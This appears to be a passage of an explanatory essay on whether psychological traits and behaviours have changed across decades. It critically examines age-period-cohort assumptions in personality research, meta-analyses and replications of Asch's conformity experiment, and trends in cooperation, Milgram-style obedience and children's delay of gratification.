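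Fosse and Winship more modestly propose assuming a sign or a plausible range for one or more effects and seeing which values remain possible. In the table above, a + p is zero and p + c is 0.1. If a researcher assumes that aging doesn't raise the score, a is zero or negative, so p must be zero or positive. If the researcher also assumes that later cohorts don't score lower than earlier ones, c is zero or positive, so p can't exceed 0.1. Together, these assumptions put a between −0.1 and 0, and both p and c between 0 and 0.1.

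Bends can narrow these ranges further. Suppose measurements at more ages showed that between 40 and 50 the age curve climbs by 0.05 points a year relative to its own straight-line trend. If the researcher is confident that scores fall with age throughout adulthood, the straight-line part must fall by at least 0.05 a year to offset that climb. Then a is at most −0.05, p is at least 0.05 and c is at most 0.05. The answer is still a range, but the reader can see which assumption produced it and reject the range if that assumption seems implausible.

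### What happens when researchers set one effect to zero

Studies of personality often make a much stronger assumption without announcing it. A researcher who reads a trend among same-age students as generational has set p to zero, and one who reads the changes in a panel as aging has done the same. Applying such assumptions to Rohrer's simulated outcome gives these results, in points per year:

| Assumption | Age effect | Period effect | Cohort effect |
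|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true values) | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| No period effect | +0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| No cohort effect | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| No age effect | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

All four rows fit the observations equally well, so no measure of fit can pick out the first.

Roemer, Bonner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond age and generations*, examined how setting the age, period or cohort effect to zero changes the conclusions drawn from personality data. They used four large datasets from surveys repeated between 2003 and 2022, with more than two million people in total. The conclusions could change dramatically, more so for differences between generations than for differences with age.

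Suppose a trait rises by 0.020 standard deviations a year as people are followed over time, and by 0.005 a year when people of the same age are compared across successive years. A researcher who assumes there is no period effect would estimate an age effect of 0.020 and a cohort effect of 0.005. One who assumes there is no cohort effect would estimate an age effect of 0.015 and a period effect of 0.005 from the same data. Both would report that the trait rises with age, but only the first would report that generations differ.

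Roemer and colleagues stopped assuming that certain effects were zero and assumed only that traits change with age in a certain direction. Age, period and cohort all seemed to contribute to differences in traits. Later cohorts were lower in extraversion, openness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset) and higher in agreeableness. Over calendar time, extraversion, openness and conscientiousness rose. Roemer and colleagues conclude that several supposed generational differences may be period effects. These results depend on the assumed direction of aging, but psychologists know considerably more about that direction than about whether period effects are zero.

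For extraversion and openness, the cohort and period effects run in opposite directions. A cross-temporal meta-analysis of students would measure only their sum and might find almost no trend even though both effects were real.

### Models that hide the assumption

Some statistical models appear to estimate all three effects at once. McCarthy and colleagues applied one of these, a hierarchical age-period-cohort model, to their personality data. The model treats periods and cohorts as groups whose effects vary randomly around an average. The average coefficient was 0.54 for cohort and 0.32 for period, and they concluded that birth cohort is the dominant influence after aging.

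That conclusion is too strong. Different combinations of age, period and cohort effects fit the data equally well, and such a model selects one by rules that few readers would notice. Rohrer explains in the LIFE Newsletter that in typical data the model produces estimates with no straight-line cohort effect, whatever the true effect is. McCarthy and colleagues did find cohort differences, but they grouped birth years into six named generations, and it isn't obvious what assumptions their version relies on. The two coefficients are also hard to compare, since most of the generations span about 15 birth years or more and the periods were three-year windows.

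They also compared members of successive generations at exactly the same age. At 25, members of Generation Z (born 1995 to 2012) were about as cautious as members of Generation X (born 1965 to 1979) were at 35. This difference doesn't depend on the hierarchical model. But anyone from Generation X who was tested at 25 took the questionnaire at least 15 years before anyone from Generation Z did at that age. The comparison therefore gives p + c again, and perhaps everyone became more cautious in the years between the tests.

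The two large analyses differ even on the direction of change in neuroticism. McCarthy and colleagues report more anxiety and self-consciousness in Generation Z, whereas Roemer and colleagues found that neuroticism fell across cohorts. The different samples and years they studied may explain the conflict, but different assumptions could produce the same conflict from identical data.

### Evidence from adults

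Researchers can also test for a period effect by looking at people who aren't students. Terracciano does this in *Secular Trends and Personality*, a commentary that stresses the difference between cohort and period effects. If a period effect had made everyone much more anxious, the adults in the Baltimore study should have become more anxious too. Their scores gave little support for powerful period effects on either neuroticism or extraversion.

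This counts against a large period effect at all ages, unless aging canceled it out. It also fits poorly with a lasting cohort effect because, given its age range and dates, the aging study included people born in the same decades as Twenge's students. But its participants may have differed from college students in many ways, so both sets of results could be correct.

The commentary also reports that social and cultural differences account for about 5% of the variance in major personality traits around the world. If so, a typical culture's average is only about 0.23 standard deviations from the world average, and it would be surprising if students in one country had shifted by four times as much over four decades. But comparing the 5% with the 20% attributed to birth cohort exaggerates the contrast, because the equivalent figure for students from all the years is only about 8%.

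Trust is an exception. Terracciano found evidence of a decline among the Baltimore adults, and Twenge and Campbell point to a decline among high school students in the Monitoring the Future survey. If people of all ages had become less trusting, we would expect declines in two such different groups, but the same declines could occur if each cohort was less trusting than the last.

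## The decline in conformity on Asch's line-judgment task

Solomon Asch's conformity experiment has its own comparison group, unlike the questionnaires behind most of the trends discussed so far, and psychologists have repeated it for about seventy years. There is evidence that its effect has weakened since the 1950s, as many of them believe, but that evidence is more limited than the usual summary suggests, and the newest replications don't fit a continuing decline very well.

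### Asch's procedure and results

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 male students, aged 17 to 25, at three American colleges. Each student joined a group supposedly taking part in a study of visual discrimination. The experimenter displayed a card with a standard line next to a card with three numbered lines, and the group members took turns saying aloud which of the three matched the standard. The others, usually seven to nine students, were confederates who worked for the experimenter and gave answers agreed beforehand. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

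Asch's task had 18 trials. The confederates answered correctly on six, which made them seem trustworthy, and all gave the same wrong answer on the other 12, the critical trials. On the first critical trial, they matched a 3-inch standard line with a 3¾-inch line. Their errors ranged from ¾ inch to 1¾ inches.

A control group of 37 students wrote down their judgments of the same lines without hearing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no errors on the critical trials, and the group's error rate was 0.7%. The students who faced a majority made an average of 4.41 errors in 12 trials, or 36.8%, so nearly all of their errors were due to the majority's influence.

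Conformity varied widely among the students. About a quarter never went along with the majority, while 27% did so on at least eight of the 12 trials. The error rate also varied from 17% on the first critical trial to 54% on the fourth, so the choice of lines matters a great deal. The three colleges had error rates of 33%, 39% and 43%. Asch found no significant difference between them, but because samples from the same period differed by ten points, a ten-point drop in a later study may not reflect a change over time.

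### Single replications and their historical explanations

Several commentators have attributed Asch's high figures to the McCarthy era, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's pursuit of suspected communists made dissent risky in the United States. Later experimenters often compared their own result with Asch's and explained the difference by what was happening in society. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, reviewed these studies:

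| Study | Participants | Conformity | Historical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen (1974) | American men | Lower than Asch's | Students of the Vietnam era questioned more |
| Larsen and colleagues (1979) | American students | Higher than in 1974 | Less activism, more concern with careers |
| Perrin and Spencer (1981) | British students | Almost none | Universities had come to value individuality and questioning |
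| Nicholson, Cole and Rocklin (1985) | British and American students | Some, at a low level in Britain | The Falklands War had made Britain more cohesive |
| Larsen (1990) | American students, tested in 1988 | Somewhat lower than in 1979 | Protest was increasing again |
| Lalancette and Standing (1990) | Canadian students | None, in a variant of the task | None reported |
| Neto (1995) | Portuguese students | Similar to Asch's | None reported |

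Lamb and Alsikafi (1980), by contrast, found more conformity than either Asch or Larsen had. They argued that conformity had been rising steadily because modern industrial societies produce more people who take their cues from others.

Experimenters thought of most of these explanations after seeing the result, and none of the experimenters measured the change in values that supposedly caused it, though each explanation sounds plausible. If Larsen had found more conformity in 1974, someone could have attributed it to pressure within student movements to agree.

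Chance is a simpler explanation for some of the change. Bond and Smith put the 95% confidence interval for the error rate in Asch's first version of the experiment, from 1952, at about ten percentage points either way. If a replication is equally uncertain, the difference between the two has a margin of error of about 14 points. Larsen's studies also differed from Asch's in ways that could matter. The 1979 study, for instance, used a different majority size and a different mix of men and women.

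Perrin and Spencer's British students gave only one conforming answer in 396 critical trials, whereas about three-quarters of Asch's participants conformed at least once. Chance can't explain this result. Perrin and Spencer called the Asch effect "a child of its time", but they also found much more conformity among unemployed West Indians in Britain than among the white students. Both groups lived in Britain in the same years, so the period can't explain the difference between them. Vine, another British researcher, reported a reasonably high level of conformity among students in the same year, 1981, and so did Abrams and colleagues in 1990. British culture is unlikely to have changed so much and so often. The particular students and the details of the procedure seem more likely causes.

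### How Bond and Smith pooled the experiments

A meta-analysis can do much better than these pairwise comparisons because it uses all the experiments and can allow for differences in how researchers ran them. Bond and Smith found 68 reports describing 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Ninety-seven of the experiments were in the United States.

Bond and Smith's inclusion rules kept the experiments fairly similar. Participants had to match a standard line with one of three others while facing a unanimous majority of at least two people who were physically present. They had to be at least 17 and free of mental disorder or severe learning disability. Bond and Smith left out conditions with added features, such as a reward for accuracy or a chance to write down an answer before hearing the others. They included experiments with the Crutchfield apparatus, in which participants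 sit in separate booths and see false reports of the others' answers. Nine eligible studies didn't report enough detail to use.

The usual d divides the difference between two groups by a standard deviation pooled from both. Bond and Smith decided against this, because people who judge alone make almost no errors and therefore hardly differ from one another. They used

d = (mean errors under group pressure − mean errors alone) / standard deviation of errors under group pressure

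Asch's published distribution of errors gives a standard deviation of 3.84 for the students who faced a majority, so d is (4.41 − 0.08) / 3.84, or about 1.13. Dividing by the control group's standard deviation of about 0.36 would give a d of almost 12, which mostly reflects how easy the lines are to judge.

This choice is sensible, but it can hide a decline. Suppose every participant in a later decade conformed half as often as before. The average number of errors would halve, but so would the standard deviation, and d would stay the same. In the 33 studies that did not report a standard deviation, Bond and Smith estimated it from the number of critical trials, so the same change in behavior would halve d.

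Across all 133 experiments, the weighted mean d was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.96). The unweighted mean was higher, at 1.06, partly because inverse-variance weighting gives large effects less weight when the formula for the variance of d includes d itself. With 30 participants, an experiment with a d of 2 gets only about half the weight of one with a d of 1.

The average error rate was 29%, ranging from 0% to 60% across experiments. Effect sizes varied far more than chance would explain. An effect near the average would almost always be statistically significant even with 20 participants, so publication bias is less of a concern here than for most effects in social psychology. Bond and Smith also searched for doctoral dissertations, which further reduces the problem.

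### The American trend

To study change over time, Bond and Smith focused on the 97 American experiments. With date as the only predictor, d fell by 0.004 a year, a decline that was not statistically significant. When they added seven features of the experiments to the model, the decline doubled to 0.008 a year and became significant at the 1% level.

A decline in d of 0.008 a year comes to 0.32 over forty years. In Asch's data, one unit of d corresponds to about 32 percentage points of error, so the fall is roughly ten points, for example from 37% to 27%. Without the controls, it would be about five points. A ten-point fall is noticeable but no bigger than the gap between Asch's most and least conforming colleges.

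Whether to believe the larger slope depends on what the moderators do. Four of them had significant effects:

- **Majority size.** Larger majorities produced more conformity. Bond and Smith used a curve that rises from 0.87 for two people to almost 1 for three and then stays flat, so this result depends almost entirely on the very few experiments with a majority of two.
- **Ambiguity of the lines.** d was lower by 0.17 for each extra inch between the correct line and the one the majority chose. People yield less when the majority is more obviously wrong.
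- **An out-group majority.** d was lower by 0.21 when the majority came from a group to which the participant did not belong.
- **Share of women.** d rose by 0.002 for each percentage point of women, which makes a difference of about 0.2 between an all-male and an all-female sample.

The type of apparatus, whether the majority heard the participant's answer, and the proportion of critical trials had no significant effect in the full American model.

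Later American experiments tended to include more women and to use wrong lines closer in length to the right ones. Both changes should have raised conformity. If conformity stayed nearly level, something else must have been lowering it, which appears in the model as an effect of date. Based on the correlations that Bond and Smith report, the growing share of women accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two slopes and the smaller line errors for about a third, while the other moderators together slightly offset these contributions.

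This adjustment is reasonable if women really did conform more. Seventeen of the American experiments tested both sexes under the same conditions, and d averaged 1.11 for women and 0.89 for men. This is good evidence that women conformed more, because differences between laboratories can't explain the gap. But half of the estimated decline comes from the adjustment, so anyone who quotes −0.008 should also describe the raw results.

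#### How well the model fits

The model fits poorly. Its multiple correlation was 0.43, so it explains about 18% of the variation between the American experiments. Q, the statistic for leftover variation, was 186.57, but it should have been around 88 if only chance differences remained after accounting for the moderators. Bond and Smith advise caution about results from a model that fails this test, and they suspect that experimenters who departed from Asch's materials also made other, unrecorded changes.

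Poor fit also affects the significance of the trend. The standard errors in this kind of model are calculated as if no unexplained differences between experiments remained. A common correction multiplies them by the square root of 186.57 / 88, or about 1.46. The reported significance level implies that the slope is between 2.6 and 3.3 standard errors from zero. After the correction, it is between about 1.8 and 2.3, a range that includes the conventional 5% threshold of 1.96. So the American decline may or may not be significant once the experiments are allowed to differ for unknown reasons.

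The results are clearer for experiments that used Asch's own 1956 lines. In the American ones, the multiple correlation rose to 0.66, and the remaining variation was no more than chance would produce. Every moderator except the type of apparatus had the same relation to conformity as in the whole American sample. Bond and Smith also analyzed experiments with these lines from all countries, controlling for cultural values. After they removed the four that fitted worst, the date had a standardized coefficient of −0.44, compared with −0.19 in the main American analysis. This is the best evidence that the decline was real, although removing the worst-fitting studies usually makes a model look better.

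#### The shape of the trend and the missing late studies

Larsen had proposed that conformity fell in the late 1960s and early 1970s and then rose again. Bond and Smith tested this by adding a squared term for the date, which allows the trend to curve. Q fell only from 186.57 to 186.49, so they kept the straight line.

That result doesn't rule out Larsen's idea, because there were too few late experiments to test it. The median publication year of the 133 experiments was 1968, and the only American report from after 1986 was Larsen's own from 1990. A fall between the 1950s and the early 1970s, followed by no change, might look much the same in these data as a steady decline. "Conformity has declined since the 1950s" is a fair summary, but it implies little about the 1980s and nothing about later decades.

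#### What might have declined

Nearly all the participants were students, so the trend is again the sum of a period effect and a cohort effect.

The procedure could also have become less effective. Bond and Smith suggest that participants' suspicion explains some of the variation between experiments, because it is hard to deceive every participant with a room full of actors. If students became harder to fool, perhaps because more of them had already read about Asch, fewer would follow the majority even if they were just as willing to yield to a group they believed was real. The control group can't correct for this because its members never meet the confederates.

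### Why 25% against 37% does not show a decline

Experiments that used confederates and the same lines as Asch's 1956 study had an average error rate of 25%, compared with Asch's 37%. The 25% is an average over replications from several decades, and an experiment from the late 1950s counts towards it in the same way as one from the 1980s, so the two figures don't compare conformity then and now.

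Replications of Asch's experiment can find less conformity on average than the original did for reasons unrelated to time. The experiment became famous partly because its result was so striking, so replications would tend to find a smaller effect through regression to the mean. Asch's confederates may also have been more convincing than most, or the students at his colleges may have been unusually conforming. Any of these would produce a gap from the first year of replications that stayed constant afterward.

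The estimated trend also isn't steep enough to explain the gap of 12 percentage points. If a typical replication took place about 15 years after Asch's, a slope of −0.008 a year would lower d by 0.12, or about four points. Most of the gap must come from something else, even if the decline was real. To show a decline, researchers have to compare early replications with later ones, as the regression does.

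### Differences between cultures

Bond and Smith also asked whether conformity is higher in collectivist countries, where people give more weight to the goals of their group, than in individualist ones. They took each country's values from three international surveys, by Hofstede, Schwartz and Trompenaars. With all three, conformity was higher in the more collectivist countries, and cultural values had larger standardized coefficients than any other moderator.

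Bond and Smith suggest that rising individualism may explain the American decline. But they gave each country one fixed individualism score for the whole period of about forty years, so their data can't show whether American values changed. A difference between countries also needn't have the same cause as a change within one of them. And the data from outside the United States are limited to 36 experiments in 16 countries, and ten of those experiments were in Britain.

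Later experiments also came disproportionately from less individualist countries (the correlation between date and Hofstede's individualism score was −0.47). People conform more in those countries, which would partly hide any decline in the pooled international data. With Hofstede's scores in the model, the slope was −0.009 a year, close to the American figure.

### Replications since 1996

A straight-line decline can be extrapolated to later experiments, so their results test it better than another analysis of the old ones would. Takano and Sogon (2008) tested 40 male Japanese students with six to nine confederates and found an error rate of 25%, according to Franzen and Mader's literature review.

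Mori and Arai (2010) used no confederates. Jarrett (2010), in *Asch's "conformity study" without the confederates*, describes how 104 people in Japan took part in groups of four, wearing polarizing glasses like those for 3-D films. Three members of each group had the same glasses. The other member, who always answered third, had a different pair that made another line appear to be the match. All four honestly reported what they saw, so nobody had to act.

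The women in the minority went along with the others on an average of 3.44 of 12 critical trials (29%), while the men were not swayed. The design is ingenious, but only 16 women and 10 men were in the minority position, so the estimate for each sex is very uncertain. In a comment on the Association for Psychological Science's *Asch Lives On* (2011), Mori and Arai added that it made no difference whether the majority was unanimous. This surprising result is another reason not to treat the study as a simple repeat of Asch.

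Mori and Arai suggested that the men may have resisted conforming because the participants knew one another, whereas Asch's were strangers. But in the largest of Asch's three groups, with 70 of the 123 students, the confederates were often acquaintances of the participant and sometimes friends, and the error rate was still 33%.

Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović (2019), in *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, followed the original much more closely, with 18 trials, 12 of them critical, and five confederates. To vary how similar the majority seemed, the experimenter read out personal details before the session that presented the confederates as Bosniaks, like the participants, or as Serbs. In a third condition, ethnicity was not mentioned. The error rates were 52% with a Bosniak majority, 16% with a Serb majority and 35% in the third condition. Across all 76 students,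 303 of 912 answers conformed, or 33.2% (the abstract gives 35.4%).

Error rates in one city differed by 36 points depending on how the experimenter introduced the same five confederates. The American decline was ten points over forty years. A change of that size could easily arise if students in different decades differed in how far they saw the other people in the room as "one of us".

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports the largest of these later experiments, run in Bern in the spring of 2021. Franzen and Mader recruited 210 students and analyzed data from 202, after excluding several who had failed an attention check or seen through the experiment. Each student completed ten trials with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on the six critical trials. Half of the students received one Swiss franc for every correct answer on top of a fixed payment.

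The students without this incentive gave the majority's wrong answer 33% of the time, and those with it 25% of the time. As in Asch's experiment, the error rate varied widely between trials, from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another in the unpaid group. Franzen and Mader call the 33% a perfect replication of Asch's 36.8%. Their test compares their six critical trials with Asch's 12 as if each trial were one observation. With so few observations, it would miss quite a large difference. The students' individual scores are more informative, because the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 errors out of six, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the unpaid group at roughly 28% to 38%.

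| Experiment | Participants who faced a majority | Majority | Conforming answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch | 123 American men | Usually 7–9 confederates | 37% |
| Takano and Sogon | 40 Japanese men | 6–9 confederates | 25% |
| Mori and Arai | 16 Japanese women | 3 people with different glasses | 29% |
| Mori and Arai | 10 Japanese men | 3 people with different glasses | Not swayed |
| Ušto and colleagues | 21 students in Sarajevo, ethnicity unmentioned | 5 confederates | 35% |
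| Franzen and Mader | 99 students in Bern, no incentive | 5 confederates | 33% |
| Franzen and Mader | 103 students in Bern, paid for accuracy | 5 confederates | 25% |

There seems to be little newer work apart from Asch-style tests of language models. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an online atlas of replications, lists the experiments in Sarajevo and Bern as successful and includes nothing later. Sigmund Freud University's *The Asch-Conformity Experiment* announces a replication that tests the same idea with a different procedure, but gives no results.

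### Does a continuing decline predict these results?

If conformity had kept falling by 0.008 a year from Asch's d of 1.13 in the early 1950s, d would have been about 0.57 by 2021, which corresponds to an error rate of around 18%. The Bern sample was 61% female and Asch's was all male, which should add about four percentage points according to the American model. That raises the prediction to about 22%, still well below the 28% to 38% that fits the unpaid group in Bern. Starting instead from the replications' average of 25% in about 1968 gives a less accurate prediction of about 11%, before any adjustment for women.

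The slope without controls fits the Bern result better. A fall of 0.004 a year would bring Asch's 37% down to about 27% by 2021, only just outside the range. So a very slow decline remains possible, but the faster one that Bond and Smith emphasized does not seem to have continued in Bern.

Some of the 33% error rate in the Bern experiment may reflect honest mistakes, in which case the effect of the group is smaller than it looks. Six of the ten trials used lines that differed only slightly, and no separate control group judged them without a majority present. The students made almost no errors when the majority was right, but a correct majority would also have helped anyone who was unsure.

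A researcher could report either no change or a decline in conformity from the Sarajevo experiment, depending on the measure. In the neutral condition, where nobody mentioned ethnicity, the error rate was almost the same as Asch's. But the students' scores varied much more, because many never conformed and several always did. The standard deviation was 5.17 errors, compared with Asch's 3.84. Dividing the average of 4.24 errors by 5.17 gives a d of about 0.82, well below Asch's 1.13. Across all three conditions, 59% of the students conformed at least once, compared with 76% of Asch's and 62.5% of Larsen's in 1974. The neutral condition had only 21 students, and the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 15% to 55%, so it is weak evidence for either conclusion.

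The Japanese results are easier to reconcile with a decline. Takano and Sogon's 25% matches the average for earlier strict replications. If Mori and Arai's men made no conforming errors, the error rate for both sexes together was about 18%. But Japan had produced conflicting results long before these studies. A 1970 study there found less conformity than a comparable American one, while a 1984 study found one of the largest effects in the meta-analysis when the majority were the participant's friends.

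The American experiments point to a modest fall in conformity between the 1950s and the 1970s or 1980s, though its size depends on the statistical controls. The newer experiments give no good reason to think that the fall continued, so Adetula, Adetula and colleagues assume too much when they ask students, in the recent textbook chapter *Conformity*, why participants in newer studies are less likely to conform than those in older ones. However, none of the newer experiments took place in the United States, and Bond and Smith thought it highly unlikely that cultural change would affect conformity equally in every country. Conformity may have kept falling among American students while staying the same among students in Bern. A large American replication with Asch's 1956 lines would be the most direct way to find out.

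## Cooperation, obedience and self-control measured across decades

Psychologists have observed cooperation, obedience and self-control, like conformity, with much the same procedures for decades. Cooperation between strangers and young children's willingness to wait for a treat both seem to have increased, contrary to what most people expect. Obedience may have fallen a little, but there is too little evidence to tell.

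### Cooperation between strangers

A social dilemma is a game in which each player earns more by being selfish, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if nobody does. Suppose two strangers have $10 each. Without knowing the other's choice, each decides whether to keep the money or give it to the other player, and the experimenter doubles any gift. The first player ends up with:

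| | Second player gives | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives | $20 | $0 |
| First player keeps | $30 | $10 |

A player always earns $10 more by keeping the money than by giving it away, but if both players give, each gets $20 instead of the $10 they would get if both kept it. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Public Goods Dilemma is a version for groups, in which players pay into a common fund that the experimenter increases and divides equally among them.

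Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) pooled 511 American studies of these games from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* and found a small rise in cooperation. After controls, the estimated cooperation rate rose from 38% in 1956 to 46% in 2017, according to Walters (2022) in *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*.

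A straight line through cooperation rates could eventually pass 100%, so Yuan and colleagues fitted the line to the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the cooperation rate. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* give a slope of 0.006 a year without controls and about 0.005 with them (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.009). From a starting rate of 38%, that interval implies a total rise of about 1.5 to 13.5 percentage points.

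Yuan and colleagues controlled for the type of game, the share of men, group size, and whether people played once or repeatedly. They also controlled for whether players could talk to, punish or reward each other, and for how strongly their interests conflicted. For a two-player game, the usual measure of conflict is the K index, which divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. In the example it is (20 − 10) / (30 − 0), or 0.33. People cooperate more when K is higher.

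In later studies, experimenters let participants talk slightly less often but used punishments and rewards more often. All three raise cooperation. Talking raised its log odds by 0.54, more than the estimated change over all 61 years (about 0.33), so a large enough increase in talking could have produced the whole trend. The actual changes seem to have roughly canceled out, because the controls hardly alter the slope. This makes the trend easier to trust than the decline in conformity, where half of the estimate depended on the controls.

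The rise is still small compared with the differences between studies, whose true cooperation rates had a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log odds after the controls, nearly twice the estimated trend. About 93% of the participants were college students, so a change in who goes to college could also have contributed. The timing of the rise is also unclear. Most of it appeared to come before 1999 when a flexible curve was fitted, but a more flexible curve showed no clear change in any part of the period.

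Cooperation rose along with urbanization, wealth, inequality and the share of people living alone. Paul Van Lange, one of the researchers, suggested to the press that people in anonymous cities gradually learn to cooperate with strangers as they would with friends. But all four indicators correlate at 0.95 or more with the calendar year, so their correlation with cooperation is weak evidence that they caused it to rise. When Yuan and colleagues removed the trends and compared the remaining year-to-year changes, cooperation was not significantly related to any of ten social indicators. They kept this analysis out of the main paper because it reduces 660 results to 62 yearly figures and doesn't account for differences in method. That is a fair reason not to read much into a null result, but Van Lange's explanation still has little support.

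In *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024) pooled 254 studies with 29,249 participants and found that cooperation also rose in China between 1999 and 2019. The increase was larger than in the United States and took less time.

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, a majority said it had declined. The proportion who perceived a decline stayed about the same throughout those 70 years. The paper also asked people whether cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma had changed, and most wrongly thought it had fallen.

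Students became slightly more cooperative in these laboratory games, but people may not have become any kinder in daily life. Mastroianni and Gilbert examined 107 questions about current behavior, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before, and found that Americans' answers hardly changed between 1965 and 2020.

### Obedience to an experimenter

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test. They had to increase the shock each time, from 15 volts to 450. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. In the version that later researchers usually treat as the standard, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts.

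Blass (1999) reviewed about 35 years of research with Milgram's obedience procedure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50*, Blass writes that the dates of the standard experiments and their replications had "absolutely no relationship" to how many people obeyed. On average, 61% of participants obeyed in American studies and 66% elsewhere. Blass concludes that extreme readiness to obey is a constant of human behavior.

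That conclusion is too strong for the data. Full obedience in the American studies ranged from 31% to 91%, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*, and the studies that Blass correlated with date ended in 1985. If 20 studies were spread evenly over 22 years and their obedience rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the total change would extend more than 20 points in either direction, so a large fall could easily go unnoticed. There are few later studies, since most replications were already decades old when Miller (2009) commented on the field.

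The gap exists mainly because American ethics rules no longer allow the full procedure. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, therefore stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the actor first demands to be let out. In Milgram's experiment, 33 of the 40 men (82.5%) went past that point, and 26 of those 33 continued to 450 volts. In Burger's, 28 of 40 men and women (70%) were willing to go on. The difference is 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 31, so the result is compatible with no change or with a large fall.

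Twenge objected to reading this as stability. Among men, the proportion who refused to go on had nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 33%, and Twenge compared the size of this shift to the rise in Americans' body mass index known as the obesity epidemic. The comparison makes the finding sound much firmer than it is, because Burger's main condition included only 18 men, six of whom refused. At Milgram's rate about three would have refused, so the increase amounts to roughly three people. Still, Twenge is right that the data are easily compatible with a decline in obedience.

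Burger's experiment could have missed an even larger change because it stopped at 150 volts. If people today are almost as likely as Milgram's participants to go past 150 volts, but much more likely to quit at 200 or 300, the experiment would find almost no change. Multiplying Burger's 70% by the 79% of Milgram's men who, having passed 150 volts, continued to the end gives an estimate of 55% for full obedience today. But this assumes that behavior after 150 volts hasn't changed, which is part of what researchers want to know.

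Burger also screened the volunteers much more carefully. He excluded people who knew about Milgram's work, and clinicians interviewed the remaining volunteers and turned away 38% of them to protect anyone the experience might harm. Nobody knows how the people they turned away would have behaved. If the most anxious volunteers would have stopped early, screening them out made the sample look more obedient and hid part of a decline. If they would have found it harder to defy an authority, screening them out made the sample look less obedient and exaggerated any decline. If everyone the clinicians turned away had refused, the overall refusal rate would have been about 57%. If none of them had, it would have been about 19%, close to Milgram's 17.5%.

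In a 2015 replication of Milgram's experiment by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues, 90% of participants pressed the last of ten switches. This was more obedience than Milgram had found, but Behavioral Scientist notes that the replication used lower shocks. The fairest comparison is with the 82.5% of Milgram's men who went past 150 volts, which is a small difference.

### Children waiting for a treat

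Walter Mischel and colleagues developed the marshmallow test at a Stanford University preschool in the 1960s. In the test, a young child can have one treat now, or two if they wait until the experimenter comes back. In *Kids These Days!*, Protzko (2020) used published results to test whether children had become worse at waiting.

Children became better at delaying gratification in the marshmallow test. *Still Misunderstanding The Marshmallow Test* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2017) describes the data as more than 30 trials from 1968 to 2017. After a correction for age, since older children wait longer, the average waiting time rose by six seconds a year, or about five minutes over the whole period. Protzko puts the rise at a fifth of a standard deviation per decade, for a total d of about 1, which is far larger than the change in cooperation.

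Thirty-odd averages are few for a fifty-year period, and the early ones come largely from children at one university's preschool. Differences in procedure could also matter a great deal, especially how long the experimenter stays away. Suppose half the children give up after two minutes and the other half always wait until the experimenter returns. The average wait is 6 minutes if the experimenter stays away for 10 minutes, and 8.5 minutes if the experimenter stays away for 15. Analysts who did not allow for this could mistake a longer test for more patient children.

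Carlson, Shoda and colleagues (2018), in *Cohort effects in children's delay of gratification*, dealt with several of these problems. They had the original data for 840 children aged 3 to 5 from the 1960s, 1980s and 2000s, matched the groups on age, and counted only the first ten minutes of waiting. The families had similar, fairly high incomes and education. Children in the 2000s waited two minutes longer on average than those in the 1960s, which Medical Xpress (2018) described as "in defiance of expectations". This rise is about half as fast as the one Protzko found, perhaps because the ten-minute limit hides any improvement among children who would have waited longer. Both analyses found a rise, and the length of the test is unlikely to explain the one in Carlson's comparison.

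Before analyzing the data, Protzko asked 260 experts on cognitive development what they expected. Just over half predicted a decline, 32% predicted no change, and only 16% correctly predicted an improvement, about half the share expected from random guessing. *Gen Z and Millennials Are Better Than Their Parents at Delaying Gratification*, published in Reason, reports that many of the experts blamed computers, phones and other technology for the decline they expected. Carlson and colleagues found the same pessimism in a survey of 354 American adults.

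### Can a theory of social change predict these trends?

The experts had a plausible account of how society had changed, but they predicted the wrong direction of change. This is a problem for Greenfield's argument that psychologists can predict which findings should shift. In Greenfield's theory, people behave more independently and think more abstractly as their society becomes more urban, wealthy, educated and technological, and these changes should reverse if the society becomes poorer.

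Greenfield applied the theory to two studies that had failed to replicate. One, published in 2008, found that participants who had just completed a racist task preferred someone who had also completed it to someone who had refused. A later replication found no such preference. Greenfield attributed this to Americans' growing tolerance of controversial beliefs and lifestyles.

This example has two difficulties. The original participants came to a laboratory at Stanford, while the later ones took part online, and Greenfield estimates that only about seven years separated the experiments. Greenfield acknowledges the change of format and treats it as a cultural shift in its own right, but it could have affected the result even if attitudes had stayed the same. The second difficulty is that Greenfield already knew the outcome, so trends that played no part in choosing the examples are a better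 test.

Blass found no trend in obedience over time. Burger found lower obedience, but the result is too uncertain to be strong evidence of a decline. People who act more independently should be readier to defy an experimenter, so a rise in independence should have reduced obedience.

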